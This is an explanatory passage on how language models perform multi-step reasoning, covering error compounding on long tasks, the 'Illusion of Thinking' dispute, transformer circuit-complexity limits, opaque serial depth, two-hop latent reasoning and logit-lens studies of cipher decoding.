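### Steps completed in a single reply

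Reasoning also allows far more steps within one reply. In a second version of the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a whole list of words at once and searched for the longest list whose total it could get right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models got beyond about six words, and these included DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. With reasoning, the results were:

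| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Step accuracy this implies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The last column comes from the horizon formula in the previous section, with a required success rate of 0.8. GPT-5's list is 18 times as long as Gemini's, but their implied step accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points.

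A list of numbers can also be added in any order or in groups, so the task is less sequential than a cipher with several stages. For a stricter test, Sinha and colleagues asked models to multiply a series of 2 × 2 matrices (grids of numbers). Models that wrote no reasoning failed with just two matrices, and reasoning again helped substantially.

These scores date from September 2025, and companies have since released several generations of models. Nobody seems to have published a later run of the test. On other tasks, longer chains still lower the scores of recent models. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for simulated 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra and one version of Claude Fable 5.1 scored about a fifth as high on 13-step problems as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

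*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tested models on computer tasks, some with six or more segments. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88% of the segments it reached, and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Across six segments, 47% and 16% of their runs succeeded. Those totals are close to 0.88⁶ and 0.74⁶ only because the averages are geometric means, which multiply back to the total whether or not later segments are harder. Such results confirm that errors still compound in current models, but they don't show whether the error rate rises along the way.

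### Losing the count

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured the error rate at each step among runs that were still correct, to check whether it rises. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write a counter that goes up by one, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had already appeared, it had to write a word for "duplicate" instead. Serval ran the task 20 times and scored each part separately.

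The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and errors in copying and adding rose little, if at all. Only duplicate detection clearly got worse, with its error rate per step rising from 0.19% in the first half to about 1.1% in the second. Some of this increase occurred because the late steps were harder. Codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier could only come up late, and the model often missed them. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed no more duplicates in the second half than in the first. But it reported 39 of 3,740 new codes as duplicates after step 200, compared with 1 of 3,860 before it, possibly because the growing list of old codes made confusion more likely.

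When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each new record, the previously perfect counter failed in all 20 runs. Length alone can't be the reason, because the block made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100, and without it the counter had worked through 400 steps of growing context. A shorter block listing the codes seen so far did even more damage. Both blocks separate the model's last counter value from the place where it must write the next one.

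In another test, Serval secretly added 10 to the counter in one of the model's own replies. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, every run was correct again within two steps. The model evidently took its count from its last reply rather than recalculating it from the records.

Decoding a Vigenère cipher depends on a count in the same way, because the model has to keep its place in the key.

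In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models written procedures such as "S₅ = S₄ / S₂, then S₆ = S₅ × S₃". The models ranged from 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters. On average, their first answers were right 63% of the time for procedures with 5 steps and 20% for those with 95. Accuracy fell by a further 24 percentage points when steps could use values from up to seven steps back, instead of only the most recent value.

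Ten of the models usually showed their working, so Panda and colleagues could locate the first mistake. On average, the models completed 89% of a 5-step procedure before making an error, but only 28% of a 95-step one. This looks like evidence that later steps are less reliable, but a constant error rate would produce much the same fall. If step accuracy is always p, the average share of n steps completed before the first error is

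(p + p² + … + pⁿ) / n

For the share to be 89% at 5 steps, p must be about 96.1%. The formula then gives 25% at 95 steps, slightly below the 28% that Panda and colleagues found. The error rate could still rise within individual models without showing in the average, because a few strong models can keep the average for long procedures high.

The kinds of mistakes are better evidence that something changes as procedures get longer. Wrong or swapped operands and skipped steps made up 22.5% of first errors in the shortest procedures and 36.3% in the longest, although arithmetic slips remained the most common. Large numbers were only part of the problem, since accuracy still fell from 60% to 34% when every value stayed below 100. Many failures involved no wrong calculation. In 43% of the incorrect results at 95 steps, the model did not give an answer in the required form, compared with 29% at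 5 steps.

Stronger models have similar trouble using earlier results in more realistic work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Sonnet on long data analyses. It reports lower accuracy late in a task and on questions that depend on more of the earlier turns.

### Less reasoning per item

A model can also fail because it writes too little about each item. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts and put several of them into one prompt. The questions were unrelated, so a mistake on one could not spoil the input to the next, but accuracy on each question still fell. At ten questions per prompt, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Most prompts and answers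 took up less than a quarter of the available context.

In the open-weight models, whose reasoning Li and colleagues could measure, the amount written per question shrank as the number of questions, k, grew:

reasoning per question in a group ÷ reasoning for the same question alone ≈ kᵐ

The median value of m was −0.54, which means that each of ten questions gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone, and the ten together get about 2.9 times as much as one question. Short and long questions lose roughly the same proportion. Questions that need little reasoning can still be answered correctly with less, so the errors are concentrated among those that need a lot. When Li and colleagues cut the reasoning short themselves, accuracy fell most on the same kinds of questions, which supports the view that the lost reasoning causes the errors.

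Training affects how much accuracy falls as a model's reasoning shrinks. Li and colleagues compared three successive training stages of one open model, OLMo 3 7B. The amount of reasoning shrank at a similar rate in all three, but accuracy fell much less in the model from the last stage, which used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

This experiment varied the number of separate questions, not the number of steps in a chain, so it applies most directly to a prompt that contains ten enciphered messages. If a model responds to such a prompt by skipping the letter-by-letter working, it omits what GPT-4 needed to decode shift ciphers at all.

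### The dispute over what the failures mean

Some researchers take failures on long chains as evidence that language models do not really reason. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that models piece together fragments of computations from their training data. The team trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every intermediate step. The partial computations behind its correct answers had also appeared more often in the training data than those behind its wrong answers.

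That finding is a correlation, but it fits other evidence about familiar material, such as GPT-4's unusually good results on rot-13. Dziri and colleagues also sorted the mistakes in the models' written steps into local errors, where a step is wrong although its inputs are right, and propagation errors, where a correct operation receives a wrong input. Propagation errors were usually more common, which they took as a sign that models can perform single steps but can't combine them. However, one early slip can cause many propagation errors, so a model that understands a procedure perfectly and slips once would show the same pattern. In the autokey cipher described earlier, one wrong letter produced two more, although the reader applied the rule correctly each time.

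*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) revived the argument with reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Its best-known test was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude's accuracy was nearly perfect with five disks, or 31 moves, but began to collapse at seven or eight disks and then fell to about zero. Near that point the models also started to write less reasoning, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped.

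In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the test measured the models' willingness to write out long lists. One model had stopped with the words "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran few trials. Lawsen also pointed out that another puzzle, River Crossing, has no solution at the larger sizes, a flaw that *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) criticized too. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those sizes.

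Sinha and colleagues argued instead that the models must know the plan for the Tower of Hanoi, since they begin correctly and continue for many moves, but that they fail to execute it. The running-total task supports this, because its instructions leave nothing to plan and accuracy still collapses.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

Limits on output length explain little of the Tower of Hanoi result. Lawsen's own estimate is that a 12-disk solution fits in the 64,000 tokens available to the models, but most of them failed before reaching nine disks. The eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, and the models typically made their first mistake around move 40.

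The result of giving the models the procedure is more useful, and both sides cite it. If the models had failed because they didn't know how to solve the puzzle, the procedure should have helped. It didn't, so their difficulty was in carrying out the steps. Shojaee and colleagues consider this a failure of reasoning because they count following exact logical steps as part of reasoning. Experiments can't settle that part of the dispute, which is about what "reasoning" means.

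A correct program for the Tower of Hanoi shows that a model has access to the procedure, but it isn't evidence that the model can follow it for 255 moves. The puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model can reproduce the solution from memory.

Random slips at a constant rate don't fit the data either. If "nearly perfect" with five disks means 95%, a constant error rate would make about a third of eight-disk attempts fail, with the first mistake in those coming around move 120 on average. The actual mistakes came much earlier and in far more attempts, so the error rate must be higher in larger puzzles from near the beginning. Possible causes are the extra disks to track, the reduced reasoning, or noise that grows with problem size, as in Raju and Netrapalli's fit.

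Random token selection does not explain why later steps fail more often. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token, it solved none of the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, compared with 18% when it chose tokens randomly.

Failures on River Crossing are harder to explain as poor execution. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With three pairs, the solution takes 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after about four. The prompt gives the rules but no procedure, so the model has to search for a solution. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of this puzzle are rare online, which would support the argument about familiarity in *Faith and Fate*.

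The most direct way to distinguish between the explanations is to give a model the procedure and one correct state, then ask for a single move. Pushkin and Abbé did this with newer models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both set to low reasoning effort. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. When the error rate is low on every move, voting can also correct mistakes, and another team used voting to complete a run of about a million moves.

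The second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, involves swapping two rows of coloured pieces by slides and jumps. Models almost always got most single moves right, but in large versions they got a few wrong more than half the time, and different models failed on different moves. Each model had the procedure and a correct position and saw none of the previous moves, so a missing plan, a long context or earlier mistakes can't explain these errors. The same moves also failed repeatedly, so the errors weren't random. Yet GPT-5.2 could solve some of these positions when it started a few moves earlier and reached them as part of a longer answer, so it did not simply lack the ability to apply the rule there.

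## How many steps fit into computation that is not written out

Decoding a 40-letter message that was encrypted with three substitution tables in turn takes 120 look-ups, but each letter of the answer depends on only three of them. A language model that answers without writing out the intermediate strings can do all 40 look-ups of one stage in parallel, but it has to do the three stages in order because each uses the result of the one before. The length of the message therefore matters less for unwritten computation than the number of operations that must be done in sequence.

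### Width and depth

Each layer of the network updates the lists of numbers for every token in the prompt at once. If the network can turn F into C at one place in the message, it can do the same at forty places in parallel. The number of steps it can do in sequence is more limited, because each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. Suppose each stage of a cipher takes ten layers. A network with 60 layers can then fit six stages into one forward pass, whether the message has four letters or four hundred.

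Moving on to the next letter of the answer doesn't raise the limit on unwritten steps, because only a written token can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom layer.

A procedure can also look more sequential than it needs to be. In the autokey cipher described earlier, decoding the eleventh letter of USZHLMTCOAYH seems to require the sixth letter of the plaintext, which in turn requires the first. But all of these steps are subtractions, so a single formula can replace them:

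eleventh letter = c₁₁ − c₆ + c₁ − k₁ (mod 26)

Here c stands for the ciphertext letters and k₁ for the first letter of the key. With Y = 24, M = 12, U = 20 and C = 2, the result is 30, which wraps around to 4, or E. A network could compute every letter this way, directly from the ciphertext and the key. Showing that a task needs depth means ruling out every such shortcut, which is much harder than finding one sequential method.

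### Transformers as shallow circuits

Complexity theorists study this question with *circuits*, networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results from this approach about transformers, the type of network behind almost all language models. The basic proof replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth, however long the input is.

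The kind of circuit depends on how precisely the network stores its numbers:

- **A fixed number of bits.** AND, OR and NOT gates are enough. The problems that such circuits can solve at a fixed depth form the class AC⁰.
- **A number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input length.** The circuit also needs majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 and so make counting possible. This larger class is TC⁰.

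Mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ circuits can't tell whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of ones. These circuits can simulate a transformer with fixed depth and fixed precision, so the transformer must also fail at this task once the string is long enough. The theorem doesn't give that length, which could be far longer than any real prompt.

The limits of TC⁰ are mostly conjecture. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey from August 2026, nobody had ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The link between transformers and TC⁰ also depends on how the hardware rounds. Real hardware rounds after every addition, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They proved the TC⁰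 limit under such rounding for fixed-point numbers, but left it open for the floating-point numbers that language models use.

### Shuffling five objects

Composing permutations is the standard example of a task that seems to need depth. In one version, five cups stand in a row, someone reads out a long list of shuffles, and the task is to work out where each cup ends up. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so a person could follow along by remembering the current one.

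In 1986, David Barrington proved that the cup problem is as hard as any in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Most complexity theorists believe NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can solve the cup problem for lists of every length in a single forward pass.

Some kinds of shuffling are easier. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) explains that the difficulty depends on whether the transformations form a *solvable* group, roughly one that can be built from parts in which order doesn't matter. Transformers of fixed depth can compose any number of transformations from a solvable group.

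Chained ciphers can fall on either side of this line. Shifts, atbash and multiplication by a fixed number all turn letter x into ax + b (mod 26). Transformations of this kind form a solvable group, so in theory a network of fixed depth can handle a chain of them of any length. A long chain of arbitrary letter tables is at least as hard as the cup problem, because those tables include every one that shuffles five letters and leaves the other 21 alone.

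Even then, the required depth grows only slowly. Combining eight tables in pairs gives four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds, and a thousand tables take ten. Nothing in the theory prevents a network with dozens of layers from handling three stages, or even a hundred, if training produces the right weights.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on the five-object problem, asking for one number from 1 to 5 at a time. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing. With the arrangement written out after each shuffle, the networks solved the task well.

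Written steps also give a network more to learn from, which could explain the improvement by itself. To check this, Li and colleagues trained other networks to predict the same intermediate arrangements, but without feeding the predictions back in. This wasn't enough for the five-object problem. But shallow networks trained this way did well at adding moderately long sequences of numbers mod 7, a problem within TC⁰.

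### What written tokens add

A transformer of fixed depth can carry out any computation of T gates if it writes T tokens. In the proof, each token records the output of one gate. For each new gate, attention fetches the gate's two inputs, and the rest of the layer combines them. Li and colleagues describe each written value as having its depth reset to zero, since the next pass can use it from the bottom layer upwards.

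Writing out a few intermediate tokens adds almost nothing to what a model can compute. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 form only 1,024 different sequences, and a circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one. The same argument works whenever the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out which problems a transformer can solve when it writes more tokens before answering. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the input, a transformer can recognize every *regular language*, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. The cup problem is one of these, with 120 states. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that computers can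 solve in polynomial time.

| Claim about transformers of fixed depth | Status |
|---|---|
| With fixed precision and no written steps, they fail on long parity and five-object problems | Proved |
| With logarithmic precision and no written steps, they stay within TC⁰ | Proved, under certain assumptions about rounding |
| With logarithmic precision and no written steps, they can't solve the five-object problem at every length | Assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ |
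| Written steps make fixed-precision transformers more powerful | Proved |
| Written steps make logarithmic-precision transformers more powerful | Assumes that TC⁰ doesn't contain all polynomial-time problems |
| With enough written steps, they solve exactly the polynomial-time problems | Proved, for a simplified form of attention |

These results all describe very long inputs, so they are hard to apply to a three-stage cipher. A 2024 theorem by Chen and colleagues is closer to real networks because it counts layers. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) summarizes the theorem as showing that composition becomes exponentially harder for a transformer once the task needs more steps than the network has layers, and that written steps can make it exponentially easier. Combining tables in pairs is consistent with this because it works only if the network is wide enough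 to hold whole tables.

### Measuring the depth of real models

Counting layers gives only a rough idea of depth, because designs differ in how much each layer does. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a finer measure, *opaque serial depth*, which is the length of the longest sequence of basic operations a model can carry out between one readable result, such as a written token, and the next. An operation on two numbers counts as one step. Adding n numbers counts as log₂ n steps, rounded up, because pairs of numbers can be added in parallel.

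Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated depths of at most 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Doubling the number of tokens in the prompt adds only 8 to the smallest model's maximum depth.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

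depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of each token's list of numbers, S is the number of tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. With 100 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86, for a total of 8,600. Doubling the length of the lists raises the total by less than 5%, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles it.

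These figures count operations such as adding two numbers, so a depth of 8,600 doesn't mean that a model can do 8,600 look-ups in a row. A look-up probably takes at least one layer, and there are only about a hundred layers. The measure is more useful for comparing models. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly in models with public weights, none of which exceeds 17,000 by their count. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If depth limits the length of unwritten chains, longer chains can't be the main source of the large gains in reasoning since GPT-4.

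Other designs could change this. A *looped* transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, which multiplies its depth by the number of loops. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal activations, rather than a token, back to the bottom layer. A hundred such steps would raise the figure in the example above from 8,600 to 860,000.

A model's measured depth can depend on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole block of tokens and revises it over up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 23,571 if the drafts are readable, about 1.1 times the 21,235 of a comparable Gemma 4 model. If they aren't, the depth is roughly 48 times as large in the worst case, although the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds. The Gemma 4 figure is above Sheffield and colleagues' maximum for public models, which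 suggests that results from different methods shouldn't be compared directly.

### Writing as rounding

Apart from any gain in depth, writing out a token can also remove small errors. The network represents a letter internally as a pattern of numbers, which may be slightly off. In the error model of Raju and Netrapalli, the network writes the token whose embedding is closest to its final pattern. The next pass starts from that token's standard embedding, so any error too small to change the choice of token disappears.

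A simple calculation shows how much writing out intermediate letters could matter. Suppose each stage adds an independent, normally distributed error, and the model gets the letter wrong if the total error exceeds four times the standard deviation of a single stage's error. One stage then fails about once in 16,000 cases. If the model carries a letter through 16 stages without writing it down, the standard deviation of the total error is four times as large as for one stage, and the letter is wrong 32% of the time. If the model writes the letter after every stage, no error carries over from correct stages, and the chance of at least one mistake in the 16 stages is about 0.1%.

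The real advantage is probably smaller, because a network may also learn to correct errors in its activations between layers. Rounding also has a drawback, since it turns a near miss into a completely wrong letter and discards the alternatives.

### Two-hop questions about invented facts

Most experiments on unwritten steps use questions that combine facts. In a *two-hop* question, the first fact determines which second fact is needed, as in "Who is the spouse of the singer of *Imagine*?" A model may have seen the answer to such a question in its training data, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it combined the two facts.

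Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 sets of facts like these, with 30 phrasings of each question. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the two-hop question ("Where was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without written steps. They then tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243 sets.

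The four models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but all four were at chance level when they did not. The two open-weight models gave the correct answers no higher probability than randomly shuffled answers.

One possible reason is that the network stores the facts in the wrong order. If Hay's birthplace is in layer 10 and Russ's marriage is in layer 20, the network is past layer 10 by the time it has found Hay. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained the marriages into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the birthplaces into higher ones, but accuracy didn't improve. Even without this training, about half of the pairs of facts should have been in the right order by chance, so the order can't have been the only obstacle. It could still matter for ciphers. If a network undoes rot-13 in lower layers than base64, it can't decode a message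 encoded in rot-13 and then in base64 in a single pass.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model's internal pattern for "Hay" as an answer may differ from its pattern for "Hay" in a question, because it learned the two uses separately. Writing the name out solves the problem because the name then enters at the bottom layer like any other word.

But the models could sometimes answer without writing out the intermediate step. Llama 3 8B scored above zero when the two facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also did better when only one fact was invented. In 17 other datasets, the model learned, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name Scala's creator. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. If it had always combined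 the facts it could recall, it would have answered about 65%, so it succeeded in roughly a third of the cases where it could recall both. This result surprised Balesni and colleagues, and their mismatch theory doesn't explain it.

### Larger models and filler tokens

Later models do much better with real facts. In a test from January 2026, one question asked which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. A three-hop question asked for the flower of the US state that was Nth to join the Union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state is Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. The questions had many possible answers, so always guessing the most common answer would score less than 5%.

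| Correct without written steps | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four hops, every model was at or near chance. Accuracy fell more steeply than it would if every hop had the same success rate. If two hops give 60%, each hop succeeds about 77% of the time, which predicts 46% for three hops and 36% for four. Either running out of layers or harder facts in the longer questions would explain such a drop. Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because users can't switch its reasoning off. The test started Gemini's answer for it and marked as wrong any response that came back with reasoning, but it may have missed some hidden reasoning.

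The scores for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were raised by *filler tokens*, which carry no information about the problem. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, placed in the context before the models answered. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three, and Claude Opus 4 scored 17% on two.

Filler also helps with mathematics, raising Claude Opus 4.5's score on 907 fairly easy competition problems from 45% to 51%. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin worked about as well as numbers, and so did repeating the problem several times. Changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference, so the gain doesn't seem to come from the instructions.

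Each filler token comes with its own list of numbers, which the network can use for additional calculations in parallel. But filler adds no layers, so the chain of dependent steps can't get any longer. Filler also can't take a transformer beyond TC⁰, because it only makes the input longer and the theorem covers inputs of every length.

The reason filler helps with two-hop questions is therefore not obvious. The extra tokens might let a model retrieve each fact more reliably or try several candidates at once, and the next section examines the activations at these tokens. Older models gained nothing from such tokens. As described earlier, GPT-4 did no better when it printed asterisks in place of letters than when it answered immediately.

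### Two hops in an 8-billion-parameter model

The ability to combine facts without writing out the steps seems to appear late in training. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of text. Some were transformers, and others replaced attention with a fixed-size memory.

The test prompt contained all the facts the model needed. It listed the birth years of three people, followed by statements that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. The model had to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group. Choosing at random among the three years would score 33.3%.

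Almost every model scored within five points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%. If a model guesses when it cannot compute the answer, a score of 50% means that it computed only about a quarter of the answers. Most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. When the prompt stated the year directly and contained no unrelated text, every model scored at least 99%.

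The 8-billion-parameter models had 32 layers and the task has two steps, so depth can't be the obstacle here. Allen-Zhu distinguishes what a network could compute with the right weights from what it learns in practice, and suggests including simple reasoning examples early in training. These models had no later training in reasoning or following instructions, so the results don't show what a finished chatbot of the same size could do.

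### From facts to strings

Another part of the January 2026 test comes closest to a chained cipher. Claude Opus 4.5 received a table for every hop, so it didn't have to recall any facts. It only had to look up each entry and carry it to the next table, as it would to pass a letter through several substitution tables. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model was perfect at two and three hops and scored above 75% at four.

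A message is correct only if every letter is correct. At 75% accuracy per letter, a five-letter word would be correct about 24% of the time if mistakes were independent.

Tokens are another difference. Balesni and colleagues chose names that were single tokens for Llama 3, and elements and states are also familiar words with well-established internal patterns. An intermediate string such as WDF has no meaning and may have no token of its own, so the network may have to track three separate letters and their order. Reversal also requires moving letters to new positions, which may be why Liu, Sun and colleagues' small models usually failed composite tasks that included a reversal.

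Without written steps, models also do much worse on strings and numbers than they could in theory. GPT-4 scored zero for most shifts when it had to give the decoded word immediately, although a shift needs only one look-up per letter. In the running-total task, no model got beyond about six words without written reasoning, although adding a list of numbers of any length is within TC⁰. These limits are probably due more to what the models have learned than to how many layers they have.

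## What a correct answer shows about computation inside the model

Suppose a researcher gives a model V0RG and the three rules used to encode it, and the model replies CAT without showing any work. The model may have computed the intermediate strings WDF and FDW internally. But CAT is a short, common word, and both base64 and rot-3 are familiar, so the model could also have found the answer without undoing the stages one by one.

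### Right answers without the stages

Memorization is the simplest alternative explanation for a correct answer. A model may have memorized the base64 forms of common words, and it can also memorize the solution to a multi-stage puzzle if the two appeared together online.

A model can also decode part of a message and guess the rest from word lengths and context, as some models probably did on CipherBank.

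Some chains are equivalent to a single stage. Two rounds of rot-13, for example, restore the original text, so a model can answer correctly by copying its input. A model may not need to know the order of the stages either. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes experiments in which models treated arithmetic operations as interchangeable when they were not. A model that treated a shift and a reversal this way would still be right, because both orders give the same result.

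The intermediate strings may also exist as text that the user can't see. Some companies hide their models' raw reasoning, and a chatbot with access to a programming tool can run a decoder.

Shortcuts can account for much of a model's accuracy on factual questions. In one study that Pan and colleagues cover, accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed questions that models could answer by directly associating the subject with the answer.

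### A test that rules them out

| Other explanation | Change to the test |
|---|---|
| The model memorized the pair | A new random letter table and key for every message |
| It guessed from word lengths or context | Random letters as plaintext, with no spaces |
| The chain collapses, or its order doesn't matter | Stages that don't merge and that give different results in the other order |
| It wrote the steps out of sight | Reasoning and tools switched off, with only the answer allowed |

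For example, a random table that turns K into M, V into C and B into Q changes the random plaintext KVB to MCQ. A Vigenère cipher with the random key XBF then turns MCQ into JDV. The prompt contains JDV, the key and the whole table. To find the first plaintext letter, a model can go back 23 places from J to M and then look up M in the table to get K.

The random table matters because it is almost certainly new to the model, which may have seen every possible shift. The model could still merge the two stages by working out a separate 26-letter table for each letter of the key, but for a short message that takes far more work than decoding it directly.

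Real tests should use longer messages, because a model will almost never guess the right string out of about 309 million possible six-letter strings. Researchers should also score each letter separately, because a random guess at a letter is right only about 4% of the time. If a model gets half the letters right and its errors are independent, fewer than 2% of its six-letter answers will be entirely correct, but the letter score is still strong evidence that it is using the rules.

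Shin and colleagues keep a chain of string functions only if every function in it changes the final answer. This filter would exclude Rahmani's sample program, in which two of the three functions had no effect. It would not exclude rot-5 followed by rot-11, because both shifts affect the result, so a separate check is needed for steps that can be merged, as these can into a single rot-16.

The answer itself can also hold intermediate results. When a model decrypts an autokey cipher, for example, it has already written the earlier plaintext letters that it needs to decrypt the later ones. The test should therefore avoid such ciphers. Its results are also easier to trust with open-weight models, because the researcher runs the software and can see every token.

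### What a high score would mean

To do well on this test, a model would have to combine the ciphertext, the key and the table in its internal activations, because it could not score well by recalling memorized pairs or guessing.

The score would not show that the network ever represented the string MCQ. The model might work out M just before it writes K, and C just before it writes V. Or it might never compute M, and instead shift the table so that the entry for M moves to J, then look up J directly. A researcher could swap two entries in the table so that M maps to R, and check that the first letter of the answer changes to R while the others stay the same. That would confirm that the model uses the table, but it would not distinguish between the two methods, because both would produce the same change.

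Success with one pair of ciphers also wouldn't show that a model can combine rules in general. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) tests networks that learn invented rules from a few examples. The examples demonstrated one rule that reverses order and another that preserves it. The networks failed on new queries that applied one rule to the result of the other, even though these queries were no longer than the training queries. The paper concludes that a high overall benchmark score doesn't establish that a model applies rules systematically.

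A low score would also be ambiguous, because the model might be unable to chain the operations or might have trouble getting single letters out of tokens. Testing each stage alone on the same random strings would help separate these causes.

### The logit lens

To find out which route a network takes, researchers have to examine its activations. Studies of ciphers mostly use the *logit lens*, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A network normally turns a token's list of numbers into probabilities only after the top layer. The logit lens does the same after an earlier layer l:

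pₗ = softmax(W · norm(hₗ))

Here hₗ is the list of numbers after layer l, and "norm" rescales it. The matrix W, which the network uses after its last layer, gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "water" has the highest probability at layer 23, a network that stopped there would write "water".

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such research, groups the logit lens with methods that interpret activations without changing them. The lens can therefore show that a value is present, but not that the network uses it later. It also misses anything the network stores in a form unlike its output. An intermediate string such as MCQ may be more than one token, so the lens may show only part of it. In the test above, even a clear signal for M would have to be compared with results for other messages, because the table in the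 prompt contains every letter and could itself produce the signal.

### English first, cipher letters last

Gross and colleagues applied the logit lens to the three open models in their cipher test, using only prompts the models had answered correctly. When Llama 3.1 8B turned *water* into the leetspeak *w4t3r*, the English word appeared around layers 22 to 24 of 32. From layer 28, the lens showed pieces such as "wat" and "wa". The cipher characters appeared only in the last two layers.

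Qwen 3 8B showed a similar sequence, with the word at layer 32, single characters at layers 34 and 35, and the cipher at layers 35 and 36. When the models translated from cipher to English, the whole word appeared as one token, with no sign of letter-by-letter decoding. This would be expected if the models recognized the enciphered word as a unit.

Llama and Qwen seem to find the word first and then encode it. The dictionary task is better evidence of this than the translation task, because its prompt gives only a definition. The translation prompt already contains *water*, so finding that word in the activations is unsurprising. In the dictionary task, too, the English word appeared before its encoded form. With leetspeak, the word appeared at layer 33 of Gemma 2 9B and the encoded form at layer 40.

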